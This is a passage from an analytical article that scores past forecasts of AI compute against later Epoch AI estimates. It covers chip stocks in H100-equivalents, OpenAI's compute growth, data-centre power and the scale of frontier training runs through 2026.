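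The shortfall in speed came from the H20, a chip Nvidia deliberately slowed for sale in China. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Without it, Nvidia's average would have been 1.24, very close to Dean's 1.22. Dean therefore forecast the progress of leading chips well but did not account for sales of a weakened one.

The larger error was in the amount of silicon. Dean correctly identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks but underestimated how quickly suppliers could expand capacity in both.

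Extrapolating from past data would not have corrected the error. Epoch AI had estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, almost the same as the 2.25x a year that Dean forecast for the world. Growth in 2025 was faster than either rate.

It is too early to check the forecasts for later years. Dean expected 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the stock will reach about 54 million by the end of the year, about a third above the forecast.

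One large supplier has kept to that pace. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 0.8 million from Google's TPU line a year earlier, a 2.5x increase. Broadcom's shipments that quarter equal about a third of what Dean expected all the world's chipmakers to produce in an average quarter of 2026.

### Errors that cancel

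The same forecast came close on OpenAI's computing capacity, again because its errors offset each other. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, the product of 2.25x growth in the world's stock and 1.5x growth in the company's share of it. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that it had 1.7 million.

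Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI started lower, at about 400,000, and grew faster, by about 4.2x, as the world's stock tripled and OpenAI's share of it rose 1.4x. Dean was nearly right about the growth in share but too low on the growth in stock, and Dean's high starting figure made up for most of the difference. A correct result after one year is therefore weak support for the 3.4x rate. If both estimates were right about 2025 and each rate continued, Dean's projection would go from 8% below Epoch AI's at the end of 2025 to about 40% below it two years later.

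OpenAI may also have been the wrong company to track. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI may have narrowly led Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and puts DeepMind at between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Dean's power forecast may have been right for the wrong reasons too. It put AI data centres at 15 gigawatts in 2025, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent in the forecast stock. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of that year. If that was typical, all the chips sold would have needed about 22 gigawatts. But only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, so the total would have been 13 to 18 gigawatts. Dean's low figure for power per unit would then have offset the error of counting chips that hadn't been installed yet.

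Such errors eventually stop cancelling because only the error in the growth rate compounds. A forecaster can catch the problem early by checking the starting value, the factors and the growth rate as well as the total.

### Training runs since Grok 4

Nobody can properly score forecasts of training compute for the period since Grok 4, because leading developers publish too little about their newer models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still listed a growth rate of 5x a year for frontier language models. That rate is an average since 2020 and lacks figures for the newest models, so a recent slowdown or acceleration would hardly affect it.

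The capacity of single data centres did not rule out staying on the 5x trend in 2026. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. A three-month training run using the whole site, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, would have used about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than the 4 × 10^27 that the trend implies for November 2026.

Developers have rarely used so much of a site for one run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. At that ratio, a run at Colossus 2 would have used only about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 4. The study estimated that training runs grew 3.4x a year and the systems 3.0x, but the difference was not statistically significant.

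The known capacity is therefore consistent with either almost no growth in the largest training run since July 2025 or growth faster than 5x a year.
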